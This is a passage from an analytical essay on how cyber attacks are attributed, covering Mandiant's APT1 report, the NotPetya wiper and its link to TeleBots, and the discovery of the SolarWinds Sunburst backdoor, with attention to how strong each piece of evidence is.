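APT1's methods add almost nothing to the evidence linking it to the unit, because Mandiant had no record of the unit's operations to compare them with. Calling the methods "military-grade" adds no evidence either. Once inside a network, the group stole passwords with tools that anyone could download, and Mandiant admitted that at this stage the group behaved much like other intruders. Its lack of interest in money does suggest that it was not an ordinary criminal gang.

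The comparison of scale depends on two rough estimates. Mandiant estimated the unit's size from a twelve-storey building at 208 Datong Road, whose 130,663 square feet it thought would hold about 2,000 people, or one per 65 square feet. It also assumed that APT1 needed translators, technicians and industry experts as well as hackers. Mueller thought 20 to 30 people could have set up and run everything Mandiant had documented, and noted that Syracuse University alone had over 120,000 internet addresses. His estimate covered only the hacking, and somebody presumably had to read the stolen documents too. But if it is even roughly right, many organisations in Shanghai were big enough to have carried out the hacking.

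Any group that steals from American companies by email needs people who know English and can write malware, so the match in expertise doesn't distinguish the unit from other suspects. Mandiant did find technical papers whose authors gave Unit 61398 as their affiliation, including one on hiding messages in Word documents. These papers still show that the unit was at least capable of such work.

Location is the strongest evidence. It makes a culprit outside China much less likely, but Pudong had more than five million inhabitants. In *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*, one of Carr's readers pointed out that the army has some kind of intelligence post in almost every large Chinese city, so hackers in any of them would have had one nearby.

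The match in infrastructure is very weak. Of the 832 login addresses, 788 belonged to China Unicom and only two to China Telecom, the company that had helped the unit with its cables. The evidence for that help is an internal China Telecom memo that Mandiant found online. Its author recommends letting the army run its own fibre through the company's ducts for a single payment, but does not mention internet addresses. The author also gives the unit's number together with its real title, which confirms that Unit 61398 is the 2nd Bureau.

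The six matches overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than six independent matches would be. Most of the table would have looked the same if APT1 had been some other Chinese state organisation in Shanghai.

### The two explanations

Mandiant wrote that the facts left only two possibilities. Either APT1 was Unit 61398, or a secret, well-funded organisation of mainland Chinese speakers had spent years doing the same kind of work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". Mandiant called the second possibility unlikely.

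Mandiant's wording makes the alternative sound absurd, but it assumes part of what the company had to prove. The evidence led to a city, and less securely to a district, but not to a particular building. The wording also leaves out several ordinary suspects, such as another army unit, the civilian Ministry of State Security, or a contractor. Thinkst (2013), a security research company, asked how Mandiant had ruled out small private teams working in a loose network. The security researcher Smith (2014), in *Late Friday thoughts on the Kevin Mandia RSAC keynote*, described a case that fits neither possibility, in which a young Chinese hacker works for his own amusement until a regional official invites him to tea and suggests that he pass on anything interesting.

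In the same online discussion, another participant quoted a *New York Times* report that the NSA was tracking more than 20 Chinese hacking groups, more than half of them army and navy units. This makes a military sponsor plausible for any large Chinese group, but it also means that many different units could have been the sponsor.

Mandiant did not give its conclusion a confidence level, and its claims varied in strength. In different places it wrote that APT1 was "likely government-sponsored", that it "is believed to be" the 2nd Bureau, and that it "is" Unit 61398. The first claim is well supported, and the last is a reasonable inference that needed a caveat.

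### Objections

Jeffrey Carr, who ran the security company Taia Global, was the most persistent critic. He argued that Mandiant had picked the most likely suspect and collected evidence that fitted, when it should have used the analysis of competing hypotheses. He had no doubt that China carried out "massive amounts of cyber espionage", but in *Who Are The Players in China's Targeting of Foreign Technology IP?*, Carr (2013) also named foreign intelligence services and professional hacking crews that work from China, or through Chinese servers, to confuse investigators.

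Carr was right about the method, but the evidence fits his foreign suspects poorly. A foreign intelligence service would have had to set its keyboards to Chinese for two years, answer a Shanghai phone within seconds, and start building UglyGorilla's identity on Chinese websites in 2004. The victims couldn't see most of these clues, so the service would also have had to hope that somebody was watching the hop points. A Chinese hacking group that sold secrets to companies or officials is harder to rule out, and it would explain the wide range of victims at least as well as an army unit does.

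Carr's second essay, *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report*, listed factual mistakes. Mandiant had called Hebei a borough of Shanghai, when it is a province some 600 miles away. It had also said that a company sharing an email address with some of the group's domains was "across the river" from the unit, but Carr measured the distance at 33 kilometres. He also claimed that the building on Datong Road was the unit's pre-school. That seems doubtful, because Mandiant cited a construction contract for a "Center Building" and listed the kindergarten separately. The errors don't affect the login records, but they suggest that Mandiant knew less about China than about computers, which is a fair reason to distrust its account of the unit.

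Carr reported in the same essay that three Mandiant executives had since told him by phone that they had considered other explanations before publishing. He gave them some credit for this but thought such a serious accusation needed a more rigorous method.

Thinkst raised a deeper problem with how Mandiant decided that an intrusion belonged to APT1. Mandiant said it grouped intrusions once it had enough indicators to show a common culprit "beyond a reasonable doubt", but it published no threshold. Thinkst asked how much weight Mandiant had given to a Shanghai address. If Mandiant had used such addresses to decide which intrusions were APT1's, its finding that APT1 worked from Shanghai would be partly circular. Mandiant could have settled the question by reporting how many otherwise similar intrusions it had left out because they led elsewhere. Thinkst also wanted more than a registration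 record to tie the networks to the unit's building.

Mueller's position was closer to Mandiant's, and probably the best reading of the evidence available in February 2013. He accepted that the intrusions came from Pudong, that an organised team carried them out, and that the team could hardly have operated without at least the tacit approval of the Chinese government. But he reserved judgement on whether the team was the army unit Mandiant had named. In China, as in the United States, people move between the armed forces and private contractors, and he could not see why an army unit would go after so many commercial secrets instead of military ones.

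China's defence ministry denied that the army had ever supported cyber attacks and said the report was "not based on facts" (Gallo and Beattie, 2013, *Chinese Army Rejects US Report on Cyber Hacking*). According to Radio Free Asia's *China Hits Out at Cyber Attack Claims*, the ministry also argued that Mandiant had relied only on internet addresses, which hackers can take over. Addresses are poor evidence on their own, but Mandiant also had the keyboard settings, the phone number and the trail of online accounts, which the ministry did not respond to. The American broadcaster VOA noted that the Chinese government offered no other explanation for the attacks and did not comment on Unit 61398.

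### The indictment of May 2014

Fifteen months after the report, American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking and economic espionage. The US Department of Justice had never brought such charges against state actors. The first defendant was Wang Dong, alias UglyGorilla. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indicted Chinese hacker UglyGorilla Wang Dong leaves telltale signs of himself*, the US government had not linked the two names before.

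The US District Court indictment in *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014) concerns five companies and a trade union. Prosecutors allege that the officers stole pipe designs from the nuclear engineering firm Westinghouse while it was negotiating with a Chinese state company. The officers also allegedly stole emails on costs and legal strategy from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld while it was fighting a trade case against Chinese rivals. In April 2012 one officer allegedly took the passwords of more than 7,000 employees of the metals company Allegheny Technologies, the day after its joint venture with a Chinese firm held a board meeting in Shanghai.

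The charges support Mandiant's main conclusion. Prosecutors named the same unit, placed the officers' work near 208 Datong Road, and listed 13 of the group's domains, ten of which also appear in the text of Mandiant's report. They had evidence that Mandiant had not published, including the records of Shanghai office hours and lunch breaks described earlier. They also offered an answer to Mueller's question about the army's interest in commercial secrets, writing that Chinese companies had hired the unit for computer work and that one of the officers had built a secret database about the steel industry for a state-owned firm.

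But an indictment is an accusation, and no court has tried the case. Prosecutors attached photographs of the five men but did not explain how they knew the men belonged to the unit, a link that was also missing from Mandiant's report. The two investigations may not have been independent, since the prosecutors could read Mandiant's report. Prosecutors did not charge DOTA or SuperHard, and Mandiant had not named four of the five men. The charges cover only six victims, so they do not confirm that one unit broke into all 141 organisations or that it employed thousands of people.

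### After the exposure

In *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, Mcwhorter (2013) wrote for Mandiant that by publishing the report, the firm risked losing much of its ability to follow the group, but that without a solid link to China people would go on dismissing such intrusions as ordinary crime. The firm also expected reprisals from China. It hoped only to make the group's operations harder for a while. The publicity did Mandiant no harm, and its competitor FireEye bought it within a year.

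The indictment gives a little evidence of how the group reacted. About 20 February 2013, the day after the report came out, one of the conspirators changed the registration details of five domains, four of which Mandiant had listed in its text. In April 2014 another conspirator set up a new malicious domain and pointed it at an address in Germany. So the group did not simply withdraw, unlike the intruders behind Miniduke and Icefog after Kaspersky described them, but these two entries are too little evidence to tell how much the exposure slowed it down.

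Other defenders benefited more clearly, because Mandiant released over 3,000 indicators, including 1,007 malware hashes and 2,046 domain names. It withheld about 500 more domain names that would have identified victims. It also published descriptions of more than 40 malware families and videos of the operators at work. Mandiant's larger customers already had the indicators, but now anyone could use them with a free Mandiant tool. A company that found hugesoft.org in its network logs had good reason to look for a backdoor, even if it doubted that the Chinese army was responsible.

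Outsiders could therefore check a good part of the report. The NYU OSIRIS Lab's *APT1 Afterthoughts* noted that samples of the malware were online for others to analyse. On the day of publication, Ullrich (2013), in *APT1, Unit 61398 and are state sponsored attacks real*, called the report "probably the best public summary" of such attacks. Carr could find Mandiant's mistakes about Shanghai because Mandiant had cited public documents for its account of the unit. But Mandiant did not publish a dated list of the logins or the scores it used to assign intrusions to the group, so nobody else could retrace how it linked the servers to the unit.

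One security analyst, J. Oquendo, ran the published data through his own tools and could not reach Mandiant's conclusion. In March 2014 he asked on a mailing list whether the firm had left out some "secret sauce". Mandiant's chief security officer replied there, in *Late Friday thoughts on the Kevin Mandia RSAC keynote* (Bejtlich, 2014), that the heads of both congressional intelligence committees, the NSA and others he would not name had said the attribution was correct. They may well have had better evidence than Mandiant did, but Oquendo could not examine that either.

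## Comparing code and delivery routes: NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, computers in Ukraine and then in many other countries locked up and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The attack looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data and offers the key for money. It closed ports around the world and cost the shipping company Maersk alone $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The program borrowed code from Petya, ransomware from 2016, but differed enough that most people came to call it NotPetya.

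Kaspersky's *Schroedinger's Pet(ya)* (2017), published on the day of the attack, described a new wave of ransomware. The company's analysts corrected that description the next day. Within eight days, security firms had shown that paying the ransom was useless, found out how the program reached its victims, and linked it to a group they had followed for years. Britain and the United States did not name the state responsible until February 2018.

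### Why paying was useless

NotPetya encrypted files and replaced the master boot record, the code at the start of a disk that a computer runs when it switches on. The new code showed a fake disk check while it encrypted the data, then a ransom note with an "installation ID". In the original Petya, this ID contained the information the criminals needed to recover the victim's key. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reported on 28 June that NotPetya's ID was random data, so an attacker who received it could not use it to recover the key.

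A reader objected under the post that the attackers might have kept a table matching IDs to keys. ESET (2017), a Slovak antivirus company, found that the key contained characters the ransom screen did not accept, so victims could not have typed it in even if the attackers had such a table.

Matt Suiche (2017), of the security company Comae, reached the same conclusion in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* by comparing NotPetya with the 2016 version of Petya, which saved the parts of the disk it changed so that it could restore them. NotPetya overwrote 18 sectors, or small blocks, without saving them. Others pointed out that most computers keep nothing important there, and Suiche conceded that the overwriting was sloppy. NotPetya also had a function that erased the first ten sectors of the disk if Kaspersky's antivirus program was running, or if NotPetya failed to install its own boot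 code. This function was better evidence of intent, because a gang that wanted ransoms would have no use for it.

These findings made extortion a less likely motive, because victims would soon stop paying a gang that could not return their data. But incompetence could also explain why the data could not be returned. F-Secure's *NotPetya is Full of Bugs and Questions* called the program "malfunctioning malware", and one of the Finnish firm's researchers was bothered by how little it seemed to have been tested. ESET also found mistakes in the separate routine that encrypted files, which made recovery harder but not clearly impossible.

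The location of the victims was evidence against the theory that a clumsy criminal gang was responsible. IBM (2017) found that the first infected machine was in Ukraine in every case it was handling, and thought criminals after money would be unlikely to limit themselves to one country. Microsoft counted fewer than 20,000 infected machines, over 70% of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. Foreign companies mostly seem to have been infected through their own branches. ESET's investigation found that these companies had private network connections to offices or business partners in Ukraine.

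### The accounting program

Ukraine's cyber police and several firms soon suspected M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian companies use for tax accounting. *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) noted that the evidence had been only circumstantial, then presented stronger evidence from Microsoft's telemetry, which showed M.E.Doc's own updater launching the malware at about 10:30 GMT on 27 June. CyberScoop's *Early indications point to Sandworm hacking group for global ransomware attack* (2017) reported that M.E.Doc's maker at first rejected the accusation.

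On 18 May, before NotPetya, ESET noticed a ransomware program called XData, mostly in Ukraine. ESET's telemetry showed that XData appeared on computers just after M.E.Doc ran. Because XData had not spread widely, ESET assumed that the attackers were tricking people through M.E.Doc's internal messaging system. On 30 June it admitted that this was a mistake and that the attackers had probably controlled M.E.Doc's update server. On that server it had also found a web shell, a page that lets an intruder run commands.

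On 4 July ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* explained how the attackers had used the updates. ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov examined every M.E.Doc update of 2017 and found a backdoor in three of them, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The attackers had hidden it in a large, legitimate component. ESET thought they could hardly have done this without M.E.Doc's source code.

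The backdoor collected email passwords and the registration number that every organisation doing business in Ukraine has. The attackers could use the number to tell exactly whose computer they had reached. The backdoor sent this data in cookies attached to M.E.Doc's routine update checks, so an administrator watching the network would have seen only an accounting program contacting its maker. One of the backdoor's commands, AutoPayload, matched the way NotPetya had started on the first infected machines.

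The dates also suggested why XData had spread so little. M.E.Doc released a clean update on 17 May, two days after the second altered update, and the attackers launched XData the next day. ESET guessed that the clean update had surprised them and removed most of their backdoors.

ESET had not examined the server itself. Talos, the threat research team of the American network equipment maker Cisco, could do so because M.E.Doc accepted its offer of help. Two Cisco specialists arrived in Ukraine on 29 June, and M.E.Doc gave them its logs and code. Talos's *The MeDoc Connection*, published on 5 July, describes how an intruder logged in with an administrator's stolen password and changed the web server's settings so that it passed update requests to a rented machine elsewhere.

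This rerouting produced thousands of error messages, the first at 09:11:59 UTC on 27 June and the last at 12:31:12. Talos compared these times with telemetry from its customers and found no newly infected organisation outside that period. The error messages and the telemetry came from machines with different owners, so they are a good check on each other. Somebody erased the rented machine that evening.

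Talos confirmed ESET's account of the backdoor and found signs of the same rerouting on 22 June, though it had no logs for April or May. It also identified the web shell as a slightly modified version of a publicly available one, so it was little help in identifying the attackers. If the shell's timestamp of 31 May is right, the attackers must have had another way in, because the first altered update had gone out almost seven weeks earlier.

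The server logs also made it less plausible that an incompetent criminal gang was responsible. Talos estimated that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc, and the attackers had given up their access to all of them in one day. A gang with those companies' email passwords could have found more profitable uses for them than demanding a $300 ransom. Talos concluded with high confidence that the attackers meant to destroy data, but it did not name a group or a state.

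### The link to TeleBots

ESET did name a group, arguing on 30 June 2017, three days after the outbreak, that NotPetya was the latest in a series of attacks by TeleBots. ESET (2016) had given that name to a gang that attacked Ukraine's financial sector, and thought the gang had evolved from the BlackEnergy group. Attackers had used the BlackEnergy group's malware to cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015. ESET was attributing NotPetya by lineage, which means comparing a new operation's tools, targets and methods with those of older ones whose author analysts think they know.

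| Feature of NotPetya | Earlier parallel, according to ESET | What another group would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| List of file types to encrypt | Very similar list in KillDisk, a wiper that TeleBots used in December 2016 | A copy of KillDisk |
| Spreads with stolen passwords and PsExec, a Microsoft administration tool | TeleBots did the same in early 2017 | Public tools |
| Ransom demand not meant to raise money | TeleBots demanded 222 bitcoins, about $250,000, in December 2016 | Nothing |
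| Entry through a Ukrainian software company | TeleBots broke into a different one in early 2017 | The same idea |
| Control of M.E.Doc's updates | A TeleBots backdoor apparently spread the same way | Access to M.E.Doc's server |

The last row is the most persuasive because access to another company's server, unlike code, cannot be downloaded. ESET added that on the day of the outbreak, somebody changed the web address used by this TeleBots backdoor so that it pointed to 10.0.0.1, which does not work on the public internet. That would be an odd coincidence if the people running the backdoor had nothing to do with NotPetya. The ransom is much weaker evidence. ESET took a demand for $250,000 as a sign that the attackers did not care about money, but the same argument would work equally well for NotPetya's demand, which was an ordinary $300.

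Kaspersky was more cautious about the code. Its *A gut feeling of old acquaintances, new tools, and a common battleground* noted that nobody had yet found significant shared code between NotPetya and older malware. Kaspersky's analysts had also noticed the similar lists of file types, but the older BlackEnergy programs processed their list quite differently. With colleagues at Palo Alto Networks, the analysts combined several common snippets of code and text into a search rule. The rule matched only BlackEnergy and NotPetya samples in Kaspersky's malware collection.

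This is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysts had built the rule from features the two programs shared, so it was bound to match both. The only real test was whether it also matched other programs, and a rule fitted so closely to a few samples may well match no others by chance. Kaspersky rated the link "low confidence" and asked other researchers to prove or disprove it. Symantec told CyberScoop that it could not confirm the link to TeleBots either.

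ESET's own wording varied. In a press release of 30 June, ESET (2017) referred to "possible origins" and "strong clues". Four days later, the firm wrote that it had attributed the attack to TeleBots, without giving a confidence level. More evidence about the backdoor in M.E.Doc's updates had emerged in the meantime, but it showed how the attackers had used the software and added little about who they were.

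### What similar code can prove

Two programs with similar code probably have a common source, but different groups may have written them. The groups may share a supplier, or one may have stolen or copied the other's work, or imitated it as a false flag.

Code matches can mislead, and an analyst who looked for the closest match to each part of NotPetya would have found several unrelated culprits. Its boot code came from Petya, whose authors were criminals. Suiche thought the attackers had edited part of this code directly in the compiled program, which suggests that they did not have the source code. NotPetya also spread through EternalBlue, an attack tool that had leaked from the NSA. The WannaCry ransomware had used EternalBlue the month before, and analysts had linked WannaCry to North Korea's Lazarus group through a different fragment of code. A match to XData was also unreliable, because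 whoever released its decryption keys said that someone had stolen the program from its original author.

ESET found a better match in April 2018, when it discovered a new backdoor, Exaramel, at an organisation it did not name. The intruders also used CredRaptor, a password stealer that, according to ESET, only TeleBots had used since 2016. Exaramel closely resembled the main backdoor of Industroyer, the malware that caused a blackout in Kyiv in December 2016. Some firms and journalists had already suspected TeleBots of that attack, but ESET published the first evidence of the link in its October 2018 report.

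Exaramel and the Industroyer backdoor handled commands in nearly the same way, and the code for the first six commands was very similar. Both used the same technique to save command results to a report file, and both sorted their targets by installed antivirus product. The main difference was the format for settings and communication. The shared functions alone prove little, because any backdoor needs to run commands and copy files, but two programmers working separately would be unlikely to build them so similarly.

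ESET thought a false flag and accidental code sharing were both unlikely. A forger would have had to take Industroyer apart and rebuild its inner workings in a program designed to stay hidden, hoping an analyst would find it and make the comparison. The forger would also have needed CredRaptor. ESET's conclusion depends heavily on the claim that no other group used CredRaptor, but ESET could only know that it had never seen another group use it. Analysts still disagree over such comparisons, as they did after the attack on Poland's energy system in 2025.

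Exaramel linked TeleBots to the 2016 blackout, but it was not new evidence that the group had made NotPetya. The case for that still rested mostly on TeleBots' access to M.E.Doc. Some reporting overstated the code evidence. Threatpost's *NotPetya Linked to Industroyer Attack on Ukraine Energy Grid* reported that NotPetya contained KillDisk's encryption component, when ESET had found only a similar list of file types.

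### A group without a country

ESET did not say in 2017 or 2018 which country TeleBots worked for. In the Exaramel report, it explained that it draws connections from technical traces and does not usually investigate the people who write or use the malware. It added that analysts often use "APT group" simply as a label for a cluster of such traces, which is one reason it refrains from naming states.

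Others were more willing to blame Russia. Ukraine's security service appeared to do so on 30 June 2017, the day ESET published its link to TeleBots. After the Exaramel report, Threatpost quoted an executive at CyberX, another security firm, who called TeleBots a group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. He may have been relying on earlier government statements, because ESET's code comparison contained nothing about the GRU.

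### What governments added

On 15 February 2018, Britain blamed the Russian government for NotPetya. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". Ministers then judged the Kremlin responsible, based on that assessment and "the broader context". The UK gave no technical evidence for either judgment. Within hours, the White House issued a short statement that blamed the Russian military and gave no evidence.

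*Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had hit Russian computers too. It had, but this is weak evidence of innocence because the malware spread automatically through company networks, and ESET thought its creators had underestimated how far it would go.

*Case studies in the attribution of cyber operations* (Kenny, 2020) counts five governments that attributed the attack to Russia and eight more that supported them. The thirteen did not all investigate separately. The Australian Government (2018) said it had relied on its own intelligence agencies and on consultation with the United States and Britain. Kenny, a scholar of international law, observes that governments publish little technical support for such statements and often fail to distinguish the claim that a group carried out an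 attack from the claim that the group belongs to a state. On NotPetya, ESET had published evidence for the first claim, and governments had asserted the second. The second claim also became an issue in disputes between insurers and companies that had lost money.

American prosecutors gave much more detail in October 2020, when a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020) places the unit in a building in Khimki, near Moscow, that its staff called "the Tower", and states that researchers knew the unit as Telebots and Sandworm Team, among other names. It alleges that four of the officers, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of NotPetya. It also alleges that several of them studied M.E.Doc and Ukraine's company registration numbers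 from April 2017, and that Andrienko, Pliskin and others "celebrated" after the attack.

Much of the indictment's account of the delivery repeats what the firms had found. Prosecutors describe the altered updates, the stolen registration numbers and the rerouting to a server in France. They say the malware went out from 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time (09:14 to 12:31 UTC), within three minutes of the times in Talos's logs. The two accounts may rest on the same evidence, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* thanks Talos, along with Google, Facebook and Twitter, for helping with the investigation.

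The charges against Frolov are more useful as a check on ESET's analysis. Prosecutors allege that he worked on both NotPetya and the KillDisk program used against Ukraine's finance ministry and treasury in December 2016. They say he designed that version of KillDisk to draw a mask from the television series *Mr. Robot* on victims' screens, and ESET had described a *Mr. Robot* picture in TeleBots' attacks of the same month. If he did work on both programs, that would explain their similar lists of file types, and ESET was right to take the similarity seriously. The indictment also attributes Industroyer to the unit, as the Exaramel comparison had suggested.

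Prosecutors did not explain how they knew what each officer had written or that anyone had celebrated. Investigators could hardly have learned this from victims' computers, so they probably had intelligence that no security firm could obtain. The department noted that the charges were only accusations. Prosecutors also equated Telebots, a label ESET invented for a set of technical traces, with a military unit. The match may be close, but ESET could have attributed somebody else's intrusion to Telebots, and the unit may have carried out others that ESET never saw.

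## Records from inside a victim's network: SolarWinds, 2020

NotPetya's victims noticed the attack within minutes because their computers stopped working. In 2020, other intruders hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, network management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds and used by companies and governments. They copied email and documents for months while everything seemed to work normally. FireEye, which had bought Mandiant after the APT1 report, exposed the campaign after investigating a break-in to its own network.

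### The second phone

FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, described the discovery to two House committees in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021). In late November 2020, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account to receive login codes. FireEye's network required a code as well as a password, so a stolen password alone would not give access. Employees often register new phones when a popular model comes out, so the alert could easily have been innocent. FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered the phone. According to *FireEye Breach Discovery*, a summary of press reports, the intruders already had the employee's username and password, so FireEye's computers could not distinguish them from the employee.

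FireEye assigned about 100 people to investigate the break-in. Its own machines were already running the investigation tools it sells and keeping detailed records. The intruders targeted specific people and information, using a combination of techniques that neither FireEye nor its partners had seen before. FireEye concluded that the intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports that they had been entering the network for several months, staying only a few hours at a time and sometimes waiting a week between visits.

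On 8 December FireEye announced that a state-sponsored group had broken in and stolen its "red team" tools, which it uses to test customers' defences by imitating real attackers. KrebsOnSecurity (2020), Brian Krebs's site, reported that there were more than 300 tools. FireEye released over 500 countermeasures so that others could detect or block the stolen tools. It did not yet know how the intruders had got in.

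### The last place to look

Mandia described the rest of the investigation at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). After his investigators had followed every other lead, the earliest trace of the intruders was on a server that ran Orion. The investigators decompiled the software into readable instructions and found a backdoor, which they named Sunburst, in an update that Mandia called "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and came to more than a million lines of low-level code. Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) quotes a Mandiant executive's figure of 50,000 lines, but he was counting source code, which is much more compact.

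FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The backdoor was in a component that SolarWinds itself had digitally signed, whereas Stuxnet's makers had needed stolen certificates to sign their files. The intruders had tampered with the build process, the automated step that turns source code into the finished product, without changing the source code. They tested the method in October 2019 by inserting harmless code. SolarWinds dates the first Orion release with the backdoor to 20 February 2020 and says the intruders removed their code from its systems that June.

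This finding was unusually easy for others to check because thousands of organisations had a copy of the altered component, and SolarWinds could compare it with its own source code. By contrast, FireEye's account of the second phone depends on Mandia's testimony.

### How the backdoor stayed hidden

Sunburst stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days after installation, which made it hard to connect any odd behaviour with the update. It checked for security products and tried to disable some of them; Mandia told the senators there were nearly 50 on its list. It disguised its traffic as Orion's routine reports to SolarWinds.

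The backdoor then looked up an internet address under the domain avsvmcloud.com. The address contained the encoded name of the victim's network, so the intruders could see whom they had reached. Depending on the reply, it either shut down permanently, kept waiting or contacted a second server for commands. This let the intruders choose a few targets from thousands of infected organisations.

Once inside a chosen network, the intruders stole passwords and the keys that confirm users' identities, which let them log in as employees. They often deleted their backdoors afterwards. They rented servers in the victim's country, named them after the victim's real machines, and in many cases used separate servers for each victim, so an address found at one organisation was of little use to the next. When FireEye showed Microsoft and the American intelligence agencies the addresses the intruders had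 used against it, nobody had seen them before.

The update was the only part of the operation that the intruders could not tailor to each victim. Every affected customer downloaded one of a few altered versions, and every working copy contacted the same domain. So FireEye's explanation of how the intruders entered its own network also showed how they could enter any of the others.

The US government had not noticed the campaign, although the departments of Commerce, Energy, the Treasury and Homeland Security were among the victims. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether anyone would know about it yet if FireEye had not come forward voluntarily.

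Senator Ron Wyden objected that the hearing made the intruders sound unstoppable. SolarWinds' chief executive confirmed that Orion did not need an internet connection to do its job. The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, had installed Orion on a server without one, so the backdoor there could not contact anyone. Wyden was right that an old and cheap precaution would have worked. The firms' descriptions of their opponent also call for caution, because a security company whose tools have just been stolen has an obvious interest in portraying the thief as brilliant. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the same hearing that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. Microsoft based this estimate on the engineering steps it had seen, and similar estimates for Stuxnet had differed at least fourfold.

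### How others found out

FireEye published free signatures with its report of 13 December. Signatures are patterns that security software can search for, and these came in three common formats. Mandia said the victims did not know anyone had broken in until law enforcement or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft told them. With the signatures, an organisation could search its own files and network logs without waiting to be told or letting anybody know it was looking.

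FireEye also used one of the backdoor's own features to disable it. Sunburst shut down permanently if avsvmcloud.com pointed to certain ranges of internet addresses. FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to point the domain to one of those ranges, and copies that checked in afterward shut down. This did not affect intruders who had already switched to using stolen passwords.

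An organisation that found a lookup of avsvmcloud.com in its logs knew that it had run the altered update, but not whether the intruders had taken any interest in it. A reply directing the backdoor to a second server suggested that they had. Finding no match with the signatures did not prove that an organisation was safe, because the same intruders also got in by other routes, such as trying passwords leaked from unrelated websites. Warner cited a press report that up to 30% of the victims had not been reached through SolarWinds. One malicious program on FireEye's first list, Supernova, also affected Orion but later turned out to be unrelated to this group.

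News reports often failed to distinguish customers who received the backdoor from those whom the intruders exploited. At most 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. In *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, SolarWinds complained that the media used this figure as the number of organisations hacked, which the company put at fewer than 100. SolarWinds had good reason to prefer a low number, but other estimates are close to it. Microsoft had identified 60 victims among its cloud customers, and the government knew of about 100 organisations. Those two counts cover the whole campaign, including victims who may never have used Orion, so they are not directly comparable with SolarWinds' figure.

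The larger number still matters because the intruders could have entered any network where the backdoor was working and destroyed data there, as NotPetya did. But the hundred or so organisations they chose are better evidence of what they wanted.

### Earlier sightings

Volexity, a smaller American security firm, saw something wrong before FireEye did. *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), which Volexity published the day after FireEye's report, describes three break-ins by the same group at one American think tank, all of which Volexity had investigated. The first time, the intruders had been in the network for several years. After Volexity removed them, they came back through a flaw in the email server and used a stolen secret key to get around the login codes. In June and July 2020 they returned a third time and copied the email of selected staff.

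Volexity suspected the think tank's SolarWinds server in July, five months before FireEye's discovery. But somebody had restarted the machines several times before Volexity's investigators arrived, which erased the evidence in the machines' memory. Volexity couldn't tell whether the intruders had used an unknown flaw or some other means of access, and it decided it was not in a position to report its suspicion to SolarWinds.

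Volexity also had evidence from the intruders' servers. The intruders had briefly left these open to anyone on the internet, and Volexity found nine of them by the unusual way they answered requests. The nine servers held certificates for nine of the group's domains. In December, Volexity recognised the group from FireEye's indicators. The think tank's server had been looking up addresses under avsvmcloud.com, and between 30 June and 16 July the replies had directed it to one of those nine domains.

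Two other organisations did contact SolarWinds, according to a complaint by the SEC (2023), the American regulator that oversees what public companies tell investors. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about security. The complaint calls the organisations "Agency A" and "Firm B". Agency A, part of the US government, installed Orion in May 2020 and reported in June that the software was trying to contact unknown websites. SolarWinds investigated but did not find the cause. Brown thought either an attacker was already in the agency's network or somebody was studying Orion for use "in larger attacks". In October, Firm B, a security company, reported that Orion had been downloading malicious files. SolarWinds employees noticed that the same Orion component was involved in both cases.

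On 5 November, Firm B asked SolarWinds on a call whether it had seen such behaviour before. According to the SEC, a SolarWinds employee answered that it had not, then wrote to a colleague, "Well I just lied." Firm B replied by email that the cause seemed to be an unknown vulnerability and urged SolarWinds to treat the incident as an outside attack.

These are allegations, and the case ended without a trial. A judge dismissed most of it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot bring it again, according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). But the SEC is not the only source for the basic sequence. SolarWinds said soon after the discovery that two earlier customer support cases might have been related to Sunburst, and that it had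 investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies. These are probably the two cases the SEC described, though SolarWinds did not name the customers.

Some reports have identified Agency A as the US Justice Department, but the complaint does not name the agency.

Firm B's identity is also uncertain. Arora (2020), chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, wrote in *Palo Alto Networks Rapid Response* that the company's software had blocked an attempt to download Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool that many intruders use, on one of its SolarWinds servers. The company isolated the server, sent indicators to its customers' security products and considered the matter closed until 13 December. This resembles what happened to Firm B, but Arora did not date the attempt. Whether or not it was Firm B, Palo Alto Networks had stopped the intruders on its own Orion server without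 realising that it had found a campaign.

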